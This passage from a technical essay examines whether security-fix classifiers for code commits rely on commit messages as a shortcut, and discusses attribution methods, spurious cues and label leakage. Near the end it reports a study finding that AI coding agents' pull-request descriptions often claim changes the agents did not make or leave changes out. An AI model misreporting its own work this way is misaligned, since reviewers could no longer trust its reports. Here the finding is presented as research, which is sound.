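In new projects, CodeBERT finds about 10 of 1,000 fixes from the diff alone and 310 from the whole commit. The rules it learns from diffs alone cannot account for the other 300, so it must have used the message for them, unless training with messages somehow helped it learn rules about code that it would otherwise have missed. That is possible, but if it had happened, the full model should have outperformed the message-only model. Heavy reliance on the message is therefore by far the likelier explanation in new projects. The evidence is weaker on random splits, because the diff alone already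 identifies 150 of the 610 fixes and the model may be using either part for those.

None of this evidence shows what the full model predicts when the message and the code suggest different labels, as they do in a silent fix.

### Swapping the messages

Researchers could test whether a model already trained on whole commits relies on the message by changing only its test input. The simplest change is to delete the message, but a model trained almost entirely on commits with messages may do badly without one merely because the input differs from its training data.

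Exchanging messages between commits avoids this, because each part still looks normal. It corresponds to Pfungst's false signals. The two explanations predict different results.

| Input | If the model relies on the message | If the model relies on the code |
|---|---|---|
| A fix with the message of a harmless commit | Score falls | Score stays high |
| A harmless commit with the message of a fix | Score rises | Score stays low |
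| A fix with the message of another fix | Score stays high | Score stays high |

The last row, in which two fixes exchange messages, is a control. A swapped message may mention functions that the diff doesn't contain, and the mismatch itself might change the model's score. If scores also fell in this row, that would show that some of the effect in the other rows came from the mismatch. The experimenters could reduce the mismatch by swapping messages only between commits to the same part of the same project.

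A third version of the experiment would rewrite the message to be accurate but bland, instead of deleting or swapping it. This would come closest to real silent fixes. For example, the FFmpeg message "smoothstreamingenc: Fix a memory leak on errors" might become "smoothstreamingenc: Simplify error handling". If a classifier trained on whole commits flagged the original but not the rewritten version, its prediction depended on the message.

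Loose and colleagues did not run such a test. The closest experiment, by Koh, Walkinshaw and Shin (2026) in *Detecting Multiple Semantic Concerns in Tangled Code Commits*, is on the related task of naming the kinds of change in a commit that mixes several, such as a new feature, a bug fix and a documentation update. They made artificial examples by joining up to five real commits from one repository, and fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on 1,400 of them. They tested it on 350 others from different repositories, with and without the commit messages. They appear to have used the same fine-tuned model both times, which would make this a deletion test of the kind described above.

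Their measure is the share of wrong answers when a model has to say yes or no to each of seven kinds of change.

| Model | Errors with messages | Errors without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model | 10% | 15% |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 19% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1, not fine-tuned | 16% | 18% |

The fine-tuned model lost more accuracy than the others when the commit messages were removed, as one would expect if fine-tuning had taught it to use them. It is also far larger than either network in Loose and colleagues' comparison, so size alone does not eliminate the dependence on messages. But the dependence was only partial, since the fine-tuned model without messages still made fewer errors than the untrained model with them, and far fewer than the 43% it would have made by always answering no.

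Removing commit messages would probably reduce a security classifier's accuracy more than that of a model that sorts commits by type of change. File names in a diff often show that a commit changes tests or documentation, so a model can identify many kinds of change without reading the message. Loose and colleagues' results on new projects suggest that the diff helps their models much less to recognise a security fix.

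## What attribution methods show and what they cannot

An attribution method needs only a trained model and an input, whereas swapping messages between commits requires a new experiment. The method divides the model's output among the parts of the input, so each word of a commit gets a share of the score for "security fix". Researchers can apply it to a classifier that receives whole commits, which they could not examine directly by comparing separately trained models. Whether the shares show that the classifier relies on the message depends on what a share means.

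### Integrated gradients

Loose and colleagues used integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). A gradient is the rate at which a model's output changes when one number in the input changes slightly. Measuring it only at the actual input can mislead. When a classifier's predicted probability for a label is close to 1, a slight change to any one word barely changes the output, so every word appears unimportant.

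Integrated gradients gets round this by following the output from a starting point where the input contains nothing:

1. The user chooses a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, such as a black image or a row of blank filler tokens.
2. The program moves from the baseline to the actual input in a straight line, so that all parts of the input fade in together.
3. At many points along this line, it computes the gradient for each part.
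4. It averages each part's gradients and multiplies the average by the distance that part has moved from the baseline.

As a formula, the share of part *i* is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the model's output, x the input, x′ the baseline and α the fraction of the line covered so far. The shares always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This property is called completeness.

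For text, the line runs between embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The program adds up the shares of all the numbers in a token's embedding to get the token's share. Points between the two ends of the line don't correspond to any text a person could write.

### Equal shares, different behaviour

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, *m* for the message and *c* for the code. Each is 1 if that part of the commit looks like a security fix and 0 if it is missing. The output is F(m, c) = m + c − mc, which is 1 if either part, or both, looks like a fix.

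The gradient for the message is 1 − c, and for the code it is 1 − m. At the actual input (1, 1) both are zero, which is the levelling-off problem. On the line from the baseline (0, 0) to that input, both inputs equal α, so the message's gradient is 1 − α, which falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. The message's value rises by 1 along the line, so its share is 0.5. The code's share is also 0.5, and together they account for the whole rise in output from 0 to 1.

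Deleting the message alone does not change the output, since F(0, 1) is still 1, and neither does deleting the code alone. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that half of the prediction depends on the message. The table compares this rule with three others that also output 1 for the complete commit.

| Rule | Share of message | Share of code | Output without message | Output without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
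| m + c − mc (either is enough) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (m + c)/2 (each adds half) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| mc (both are needed) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| m + (1 − m)c⁹ (either is enough) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three rules have identical attribution shares but respond differently to deletion. Any method that divides the whole output among the inputs and treats interchangeable inputs alike must give each of the two inputs half, so the identical shares are not specific to integrated gradients.

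The last rule matters more for commits. Because *c*⁹ stays close to zero until *c* is nearly 1, the message accounts for most of the rise in the output along the line and receives 90% of the attribution, even though the classifier would give the same answer without it.

The choice of baseline also changes what the method measures. If the baseline is (0, 1), with the code present and only the message missing, completeness requires the message's share to equal F(1, 1) − F(0, 1), which is 0 for the first rule and 1 for the third. This is the correct effect of deleting the message, but a deletion test gives the same number with two runs of the model and no gradients.

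### Relevance propagation and the copyright tag

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no baseline. It starts from the model's output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, until every part of the input has a score. Each neuron divides the relevance it has received among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer. If *j* has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores of all the pixels in an image add up to the output. These scores can be displayed as colours in a heatmap.

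Contributions can also be negative, which can make the simple rule unstable. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, the two inputs would receive 180 and −174, which still add up to 6 but are hardly informative. Researchers have developed variants, such as ones that handle positive and negative contributions separately. The user has to choose among them, and the choice affects the heatmap.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used the method to compare two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a simple linear model. The two performed almost equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the Fisher vector classifier. Average precision measures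 how well a classifier ranks images, out of 100.

The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, whereas the older classifier's often highlighted the bottom left corner, where some photographs had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. Researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing the pattern. The test pictures had the tags too, so the problem didn't show up in the classifier's score.

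The researchers then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They also placed a sports car on a green meadow. The older classifier correctly found no horse, but adding the tag made it report one, just as Pfungst's false signals had made Hans give wrong answers.

These edits show that the tag could decide the classifier's answer. The classifier also used other evidence, since it ranked horses well overall even though roughly four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag.

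### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) because nobody can study a heatmap for every image in a large collection. SpRAy groups similar heatmaps so that a person has to inspect only a few examples from each group. It computes a heatmap for every image of one class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same small size, and links each one to its nearest neighbours. It then finds clusters that have few links to the rest. The eigenvalues of this network of links indicate how many clusters there are.

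SpRAy found four clusters among the older classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures. Heatmaps in one cluster highlighted a horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. The remaining two clusters highlighted the copyright tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag, so this tested whether SpRAy could find it again.

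It also found a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound on horses. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others by repeating their border pixels. For pictures of aeroplanes, this usually produced bands of plain blue sky, and the network had learned to treat the bands as evidence of an aeroplane. People had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without spotting this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

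SpRAy groups heatmaps partly by where the highlighted areas are. This works for a tag that is always in the same corner of an image, but a word that a classifier uses as a shortcut can be anywhere in a commit. To use the method on commits, researchers would first have to sort tokens into categories such as message, header and changed line.

### Attribution on commits

In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Loose and colleagues applied integrated gradients to CodeBERT and found that the commit message received most of the attribution. Its share was larger for security fixes than for harmless commits. One likely reason is that security fixes tend to contain words that suggest a fix. Harmless commits mostly lack these words, and an attribution method cannot give a share to a missing word.

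The result agrees with the finding that models do almost as well from the message alone, but it is weaker evidence that they rely on the message than it appears. The last rule in the table shows that a message can receive 90% of the attribution even when the model would reach the same answer from the code alone. Attribution therefore doesn't show how the full model would classify a silent fix.

The researchers also examined models trained on code alone, in which file headers had the highest attribution per token. Headers were a plausible shortcut because the file paths in them can reveal the project. But when the researchers retrained the models without headers, the scores changed by no more than the usual variation between runs.

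There are two possible explanations for this. The original models may not have needed the headers much, despite the high attribution. Or they may have relied on them, while the retrained models picked up the same information elsewhere, for instance from function names typical of one project. Retraining shows that a model can reach that score without headers, but it doesn't show that the original models ignored them. To find out, the researchers would have had to change the headers in the test data without retraining the models. Under either explanation, deleting headers doesn't solve the problem, and the high attribution score poorly predicted the effect of removing them.

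Per-token and total attribution can also suggest different shortcuts, even when both are calculated correctly. Suppose a diff has 10 header tokens, each with a 0.02 share of the attribution, and 200 context tokens, each with a 0.002 share. The headers score ten times as high per token, but the context receives 0.4 in total and the headers 0.2.

The later version of the paper, published for a conference in October 2026, drops both the message attribution and the retraining without headers. It keeps one attribution experiment, on an 80-billion-parameter model trained on code alone. The researchers took 500 commits, half of them fixes, and averaged the attribution of the top 5% of tokens in each category. The changed lines scored no higher than the headers or the surrounding context. Adding lines logically connected to the edit did not change the pattern. The paper calls the analysis a supporting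 diagnostic, because attribution reflects "input sensitivity rather than causal reliance".

Dropping the message attribution barely weakens the argument. The evidence that models rely on the message came from training them on different inputs, and attribution could not resolve what that evidence left open. Losing the header experiment matters more. It was the only time the researchers followed up an attribution result with an intervention, and the intervention did not support the obvious reading that headers drive the predictions. Someone who reads only the later version learns that headers score as high as the edit itself and could easily draw that conclusion.

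The remaining result is also hard to interpret, because a model might give changed lines no special weight whether it ignored the edit or understood it. In the FFmpeg example, a reader has to look at unchanged lines to see that the fix prevents a leak. The paper's illustration of that commit also shows absolute values, so a token that lowers the score for "security fix" looks the same as one that raises it, and the values no longer add up to the change in output.

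### What the critics found

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heatmaps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and recomputed the heatmaps. This removes what the network learned, so the heatmaps should look very different. For some popular methods, such as guided backpropagation, they hardly changed. These methods mostly traced the edges in the picture, and their heatmaps look convincing because objects have edges.

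Plain gradients passed the test. The result for integrated gradients was less clear, because the method multiplies the gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so an object's outline can remain visible even when the gradients are meaningless. A similar check would be useful for commits, using a model trained on shuffled labels. If headers still had the highest attribution per token, the cause would be the header tokens themselves rather than anything the model had learned about security.

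A method can pass this test and still be of little help to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added cues to image collections, trained models that demonstrably relied on those cues, and tested whether explanation methods would reveal them to a user who had not been told about them. The methods did badly, especially with cues that have no clear location, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a cue in models that did not use it.

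*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical reason for such failures. It covers methods that, like integrated gradients, are both complete, in the sense defined above, and linear, meaning that a feature's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for each model. The paper proves that if the possible models are flexible enough, as neural networks are, these methods can do no better than random guessing at some common questions about a model's behaviour, including whether it relies on a spurious feature.

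Suppose a model has a single input *x*, and its output is 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the actual input *x* = 1. Completeness gives *x* a share of 1. If the output rises steadily between those points, raising *x* a little further would probably raise it again. If the output rises to 2 and is falling by *x* = 1, raising *x* a little further would lower it. The share is the same in both cases because it depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints.

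The theorem shows that models can behave this awkwardly, but not how often trained models do. It doesn't justify dismissing every heatmap, since one of them led researchers to the copyright tag. But an attribution share alone cannot guarantee an answer. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. For commits, the experiment with bland, rewritten messages would do this.

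Attribution methods can also disagree with each other. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied two of them to networks that played Breakout, a video game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The trained networks dig a tunnel through the wall. Relevance propagation highlighted the tunnel more and more as training went on, while maps based on plain gradients never did. The researchers counted this in favour of relevance propagation, which seems fair, but they could judge the maps only because they could watch the networks dig.

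### Suspects and proof

Defenders of attribution can accept most of this criticism. In their view, a heatmap suggests which feature a model relies on, and an intervention is needed to confirm it. With the copyright tag, the heatmap highlighted a corner of the picture, and the edits showed that the corner mattered. Without the heatmap, nobody would have thought to remove the tag. Attribution also raised the suspicion about the headers, which the researchers then followed up.

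This defence works better when attribution points to a harmless feature, since the only result is an unnecessary experiment. Missing a cue is more serious because no experiment follows, and the model may be judged sound and put into use. The 2022 study found both kinds of error.

Attribution was unlikely to help much in identifying commit messages as a possible shortcut, because the message is a known part of the input and earlier studies had already tested the effect of removing it. Attribution is more useful for finding shortcuts within the code, where nobody has a complete list of possible cues.

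### Whether corrections work

Once attribution finds a cue, the next step is to stop the model from using it. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended SpRAy to larger collections and added a family of corrections called class artifact compensation (ClArC). The paper reports that ClArC substantially reduced models' reliance on cues in several image collections, including ImageNet, which has more than a million pictures.

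ClArC works on a network's internal representation of an image, a long list of numbers *a*. The researchers compare representations of images with and without the cue and find the direction *v* in which they differ. One version, P-ClArC, adjusts every representation so that its component in that direction equals the average for images without the cue. If *v* has length 1 and *z* is that average representation, the new representation is

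a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Suppose an image's representation is two numbers, (3, 5), where the second encodes the tag and averages 1 in untagged images. The correction changes the representation to (3, 1), so the rest of the network receives no information about whether the image had a tag. The method relies on the cue having its own direction. If the same direction also encodes something useful, the correction removes that too.

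Another approach is to penalise a model during training whenever its heatmap highlights the wrong area. Anders and colleagues note that earlier work had shown a model can be manipulated to produce almost any heatmap while its predictions stay the same. Training can therefore correct the heatmap without changing what the model relies on.

In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five corrections on nine sets of images, some artificial and some medical. Most sets had only 800 training images and at least one class in which the cue took its usual value 98% of the time. That left eight training images for each rare combination of class and cue. They split the test images into four groups, by class and by whether the cue was present, and measured accuracy in each. Guessing gives 50%. The table averages their results over the nine sets.

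| Correction | What it does | Mean accuracy of the four groups | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 65% | 22% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with large errors | 71% | 48% |
| P-ClArC | Neutralises the cue's direction | 75% | 48% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the cue's direction | 79% | 61% |
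| CFKD | Adds edited images to the training data | 84% | 63% |

All five methods helped on average, but none came close to solving the problem, and some did not help in every case. On one version of a collection of tissue images from two hospitals, RR-ClArC and CFKD did not improve mean accuracy, while deep feature reweighting, the simplest method, raised it the most, from 75% to 82%.

These figures also make attribution look more effective than it is in practice. Every method except CFKD needs labels showing which images contain the cue, and for the table the researchers supplied correct ones. Outside an experiment, someone has to find the cue first, so they repeated the test with labels from SpRAy. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine sets. On the other five, the two ClArC methods kept about three quarters of their average gain, but in one case RR-ClArC lowered the model's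 score from 72.5% to 69%.

SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the cue was background brightness. It did much worse with a watermark that varied from faint to bold. Only 6 of the 30 images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there. With photographs of faces, where the intended cue was gender, it tended to group images by background colour instead. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the groups by hand. They knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced their results. This supports the warning about unknown cues from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues.

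CFKD, the most successful method, edits an image until the model's prediction changes, rather than using heatmaps. It then asks a teacher whether the edited image really belongs to the new class. If the teacher disagrees, the image is added to the training data with its original label. CFKD therefore relies on interventions both to find the cue and to correct for it. The result may be somewhat optimistic because a second model, trained on balanced data, served as the teacher in place of a human expert. Bender also helped develop the method.

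All of these experiments used images. Part of the problem is easier with commits because the message is a separate field, so developers can leave it out of the classifier's input without finding any direction inside the network. Cues such as a project's naming habits appear throughout the code, so correcting for them would first require a reliable way to identify them.

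## Whether the message is a spurious cue, a leaked label or fair evidence

Whether to leave the commit message out of a classifier's input depends on why the message predicts the label. The message may be fair evidence, because the developer who wrote it knows what the change does. It may contain a leaked label, because some researchers found their security fixes by searching messages for security terms. Or it may be a spurious cue that predicts the label in the collected data but fails on silent fixes. More than one of these can be true of the same dataset.

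### The case for using the message

Sawadogo, Bissyandé and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Catch Security Patches*, treat the message and the code as two views of one change, either of which can make an analyst suspect a security fix. They train one classifier on each view, and each classifier then labels new commits for the other to learn from until the two agree. The researchers use only information available at commit time, which excludes later advisories but includes the message.

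Maintainers seem to pay attention to messages too. Sawadogo and colleagues compared 1,000 Linux commits that cited a CVE number with 1,000 that did not, and maintainers accepted the commits that cited one a median of fifteen hours sooner. The maintainers may have already known about some of these flaws from private reports, so the message may not be why they acted faster.

A company that wants early warning would lose a lot by dropping the message. A tool that reads messages can often flag an openly described fix weeks before its advisory appears. In new projects, CodeBERT finds about 320 more of every 1,000 fixes when it reads messages than when it reads diffs, and few users would give those up to have a tool that judges only code.

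This is a good reason to use the message, but it assumes that the test scores are right. The scores may be wrong if the labels came from the messages.

### When the label comes from the message

The clearest example of a leaked label is in the extended part of *JavaVFC* (2024), a collection of Java commits. *JavaVFC* searched commit messages for security terms, checked samples by hand and adjusted the search until more than 70% of the matches were real fixes. It then ran the search on 34,321 repositories and used the matches as its extended set of fixes. A classifier could reproduce these labels, including the wrong ones, by learning the search terms.

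Other collections use the message less directly. *SPI* started with 344,519 commits from four C projects and kept about 40,500, mostly by discarding commits whose messages contained none of its keywords, which included broad terms such as "fail", "valid" and "limit". Security researchers then examined the remaining commits, including their code, and classed about half as fixes. Both classes had passed the filter, so a keyword alone cannot separate them. But the filter discarded fixes with uninformative messages before anyone looked at their code. In a test on 238 Linux fixes with CVE numbers, it missed about one in ten.

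The message can also determine which commits count as harmless. *Detecting Security Fixes in Open-Source Repositories using Static Code Analyzers* (2021) took random commits from the same repositories as its fixes and accepted them as harmless unless a keyword in the message or a manual check suggested otherwise. A silent fix picked this way would probably enter the training data as harmless, and the model would learn to associate bland messages with harmless code. *A ground-truth dataset of real security patches* (2021) also used keywords to clean up its 110,161 harmless commits.

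Loose and colleagues list six of their 20 source collections as using pattern matching, often on the message. They therefore call reliance on the message "methodologically circular".

Sometimes a commit message is edited later in a way that reveals the label. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects, tells those that use the version control system Subversion to add the CVE number to the original commit's message once the flaw is public. It advises against this in Git, where editing published commits causes problems. A message collected after such an edit contains information that no user had when the commit appeared. This is data leakage in the strict sense, and a classifier that learns from it will do worse in use. Keywords that the developer wrote at the time are different, because users will have them too. They can help the classifier find fixes, but they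 make its test score a poor guide to how many it finds.

### What the expert audit found

To check their labels, Loose and colleagues drew 200 commits from their C and C++ collection, split equally among harmless commits, fixes with a CVE number and fixes without one. Two security experts judged each commit independently, and a third settled the 11 disagreements. Under the strict standard, a commit counted as a security fix only if it addressed a security-relevant pattern that an attacker could reasonably exploit. Under the looser standard, it had to address such a pattern, but the pattern did not have to be exploitable.

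| Label in the collection | Share of the collection | Labels the experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 67.6% | 92.4% |
| Fix with a CVE number | 13.0% | 91.1% |
| Fix without a CVE number | 19.5% | 28.8% (66.7% on the looser standard) |

One mislabelled commit, from the web cache Varnish, corrects an instruction that initialised too little memory. The mistake was harmless because the program initialises all of that memory again before every use, but the commit is labelled as a security fix.

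The audit allows an estimate of how a classifier that always gave the experts' answer would score against the collection's labels. Of every 1,000 commits in the collection, about 325 are labelled "security fix", but the experts would confirm only about 175 of those. They would also find about 51 fixes among the commits labelled harmless. The classifier would therefore have a precision of 0.77, a recall of 0.54 and an F1 of 0.63. CodeBERT agrees with the labels more closely than the experts do, with an F1 from messages alone of 0.86 on random splits and 0.77 on new projects.

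To do this, it has to predict the labelling errors. No classifier could predict random errors, but a keyword search makes errors that depend on the wording of the message. If a message mentions an overflow in a test program that no attacker can reach, a keyword search marks the commit as a security fix, and so does a classifier trained on the results. The test then counts the classifier's mistake as a correct answer. Loose and colleagues likewise conclude that the strong results from messages partly reflect the labelling process.

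The size of this effect is uncertain. On the looser standard, the perfect judge would reach an F1 of 0.80, which is above CodeBERT's score on new projects but below 0.86. Chance could explain that last gap, since the audit covered only about 67 commits per group. Some of the predictable errors may also come from particular projects, which a message can reveal by naming components. Leaked labels can't be the whole explanation, since messages also did better than code in Cui and colleagues' data, which they collected without a keyword search.

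A cleaner test would repeat the comparison using only fixes with CVE numbers. Loose and colleagues built such a collection, with 35,399 commits and labels that are about 92% correct, but they trained models only on its code.

### Why developers write silent messages

Users remain exposed to a flaw until they install the repaired version, and an attacker who recognises the fix before then can work backwards to the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, developers therefore discuss the flaw in private, commit the fix without mentioning security, release a new version and only then announce the vulnerability.

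The Apache Software Foundation's rules follow this order and forbid any mention of security in the commit message. Another of its guides recommends combining the fix with a general cleanup that obscures it. This disguises the diff as well as the message, so a classifier that ignores messages can still be misled.

The Linux kernel's developers are less secretive. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, they prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready and will delay it by at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. They keep confidential details, such as CVE information, out of the published fix unless the person who reported the flaw agrees. These rules don't stop developers from describing the bug itself, and a classifier can still use a message that mentions a crash or an invalid pointer.

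Keeping quiet about a flaw also protects users less than it used to. In Open Source For You's *Public Linux Code Commits Trigger Early Dirty Frag Disclosure* (2026), a developer describes finding a way to exploit a Linux flaw by reading public commits. The kernel's security team had planned to keep the flaw secret until 12 May, but it came out on 7 May. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) reports that his server logged probes for a flaw in a web library minutes after he publicly proposed the fix.

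Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Merges New Linux Kernel Security Bug Guidelines* (2026) describes new guidance that developers should handle most security bugs in public, including most of those found with AI assistants. If other projects do the same, commit messages may become a more reliable sign of a security fix. How well the message predicts the label depends partly on a convention that projects can change.

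### How much security messages reveal

For *On the Informativeness of Security Commit Messages*, Islam and Zacchiroli collected 50,673 messages from fixes linked in public vulnerability records. They searched the messages for six kinds of information: a vulnerability number, a category of weakness, a severity, a security term, an action such as "fix", and a word for a fault, such as "bug". They rated a message good if it had an action, a security term and a word for a fault, medium if it had an action and one of the other two, and very poor if it had none of the six.

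| Level | GitHub, to August 2022 | GitHub, to October 2025 | Other hosts, to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or very good | 11.9% | 10.3% | 36.5% |
| Medium | 32.5% | 31.0% | 41.7% |
| Poor or very poor | 55.6% | 58.6% | 21.8% |

No message contained all six kinds of information. The decline on GitHub looks small because the later column includes the earlier messages. Subtracting them leaves 9,940 newer messages, of which about 8% are good or very good.

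The differences between software ecosystems are much larger. About 39% of messages for Linux fixes are good, compared with 7% for the JavaScript packages on npm and 3% for the Java packages on Maven. A classifier that learned to rely on Linux messages would often get little useful information from the messages in a Java package. Messages that follow Conventional Commits, a popular convention in which each message starts with a label such as "fix:", are good less often than the rest, at 8% compared with 23%.

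All these fixes eventually appeared in a public record, so the figures leave out those that developers never disclosed.

### Messages that contradict the code

A message can also be wrong. In *CodeFuse-CommitEval*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models notice when a message does not match its diff. Starting from 50,000 real commits, they had a language model alter messages in one of seven ways, such as naming the wrong file, writing "remove" for "add", claiming an extra change or giving a false purpose. After automatic checks, they had 52,127 message-diff pairs, about 38% with an altered message.

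On average, six open models flagged 86% of the altered messages but also 36% of the accurate ones. They were good at detecting a wrong file or component but worse at detecting a false purpose. That weakness matters for silent fixes, because a developer who presents a security fix as a cleanup may describe the edit correctly and hide only its purpose.

Mismatches are much rarer in practice than in this test. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests from five AI coding agents. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits, with a description for reviewers. The researchers looked for simple signs of a mismatch, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed. They found serious mismatches in 1.7% of the pull requests, ranging from 0.4% for the agent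 Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. These figures are rough because the method missed almost half of the mismatches in a sample the researchers labelled by hand.

When so few messages are wrong, automatic checking would produce mostly false alarms. The best model in Zhang and colleagues' basic test caught 89% of the altered messages and flagged 20% of the accurate ones. If 17 of 1,000 messages were wrong, it would catch about 15 of them and also flag about 197 accurate ones.

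### Four kinds of message

A classifier meant to judge the code may instead flag commits whose messages sound like security fixes. Relying on the message is a shortcut only if it fails where judging the code would still work. The table compares the two methods, judging the message and judging the code, on commits that do fix a flaw.

| Message | Going by the message | Judging the code | Does the case expose a shortcut? |
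|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and clear | Finds the fix | Finds it if the diff shows enough | No |
| Silent | Misses the fix | Finds it if the diff shows enough | Yes, if the diff shows enough |
| Mistaken | Repeats the developer's mistake | Finds it if the diff shows enough | Yes, if the label is correct |
| Written by an AI agent about its own change | Depends on the agent's account | Finds it if the diff shows enough | Only if the account is misleading |

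When the message is honest and clear, like the one about the FFmpeg memory leak, both rules can give the same answer, so testing on such commits can't distinguish between them.

A **silent** message can show whether a classifier judges the message or the diff, but only when the diff contains enough information to recognise the fix. If the developer has buried the fix in a cleanup and the code needed to recognise it is in another file, judging the diff fails too, and removing the message from the training data would not help. Some evidence suggests that a model with access to both can use the code when the message is uninformative. *SPI* reports that its classifier recognised 75% of the fixes whose messages gave no clear sign of a vulnerability. The classifier had trained on other commits from the same four projects, so the result may not hold for other projects.

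A **mistaken** message comes from a developer who misunderstands the change, for example by taking a security flaw for an ordinary bug. The classifier repeats the mistake, but the test may not show it. If nobody else notices the flaw, the commit never gets a CVE number, and the collection will probably list it as harmless. Calling a harmless bug a vulnerability can also produce a wrong label. Only an independent review of the code, like the audit, would reveal either error.

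When an AI agent describes its own change, the value of the message depends on what information the agent had. If its instructions mentioned a vulnerability, the message can add information that the diff lacks, just as a developer's can. If it had only the code, the message is one model's interpretation of that code, and a classifier that relies on it inherits any errors. Gong and colleagues manually categorized 432 descriptions that had partial or serious mismatches with the code changes. In 45%, the main fault was claiming changes the agent had not made, which could cause a false alarm if the claimed change was a security fix. Another 22% left out significant changes, so a fix among them could go unnoticed. The same problem arises whenever one AI system judges another by the other's description of its own work.

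### Which task makes it a shortcut

If a tool's task is to warn users of security fixes as early as possible, using everything public about a commit, the message is fair evidence because users want the tool to read it. The tool will miss many silent fixes, and its makers should say so.

If the task is to find silent fixes, or to judge whether a code change repairs a flaw, relying on the message is a shortcut, because the classifier misses fixes that could be identified from the code.

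A single test score can hide this difference. Suppose a tool catches 80% of openly described fixes and 5% of silent ones, and 43% of fixes are silent, the share Hasan and colleagues found for Java libraries. The tool catches about 48% of all fixes. On a test set built by keyword search, which contains almost no silent fixes, it would score close to 80%. A company that already follows public announcements and wants to find the remaining fixes should expect the tool to catch about 5% of them.

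## What models learn from the code alone

Finding silent fixes requires a classifier that can judge code. Removing the commit message forces a model to use the code, but the model may still not learn to recognise a repaired flaw. It may pick up another cue, or the code it receives may not show whether a flaw was repaired. After comparing messages with code, Loose and colleagues ran the rest of their experiments on code alone.

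### Learning the project

On new projects, the F1 of the code-only classifiers is 16% to 28% lower than on a random split. The word counter loses about as much as the neural networks, so part of the drop must come from project-specific vocabulary. In a plot of CodeBERT's internal representations, commits from the same project lay close together both before and after fine-tuning.

A model that has learned only which projects have many fixes can't distinguish between commits in the same project. It wouldn't help someone who monitors one project for years, though that person may want a tool fitted to that project's habits.

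The mix of projects also distorts tests that split the data by date. The researchers moved a fixed-size window through the collection in date order and trained a new CodeBERT at each position. F1 fell from 0.62 to 0.29 as the window advanced, while the test sets contained more unfamiliar projects and fewer fixes. A temporal split of this collection therefore mostly measures which projects researchers happened to collect from which years.

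### Larger models

Models with fewer than a billion parameters barely beat the word counter on new projects. Extra pretraining on C++ code or on commits made no measurable difference, nor did doubling the input length. Only the two largest fine-tuned models, with 14 and 80 billion parameters, were clearly better, mainly on the smaller collection in which every fix has a CVE number.

The table gives F1 and then PD-S for four classifiers on new projects. UniXcoder is a small code model, and RepoSPD is an existing system that adds information from other files in the repository to UniXcoder's input.

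| Classifier | Fixes with CVE numbers only | Broader C and C++ collection |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.51 / 0.98 |
| UniXcoder (125 million parameters) | 0.59 / 0.93 | 0.49 / 0.99 |
| RepoSPD | 0.66 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next (80 billion parameters) | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.59 / 0.98 |

The largest model caught about 180 of every 1,000 CVE-confirmed fixes, twice as many as the word counter. Training it on commits in all languages raised this to 200, the most any fine-tuned model in the study caught from code alone while flagging at most 0.5% of harmless commits.

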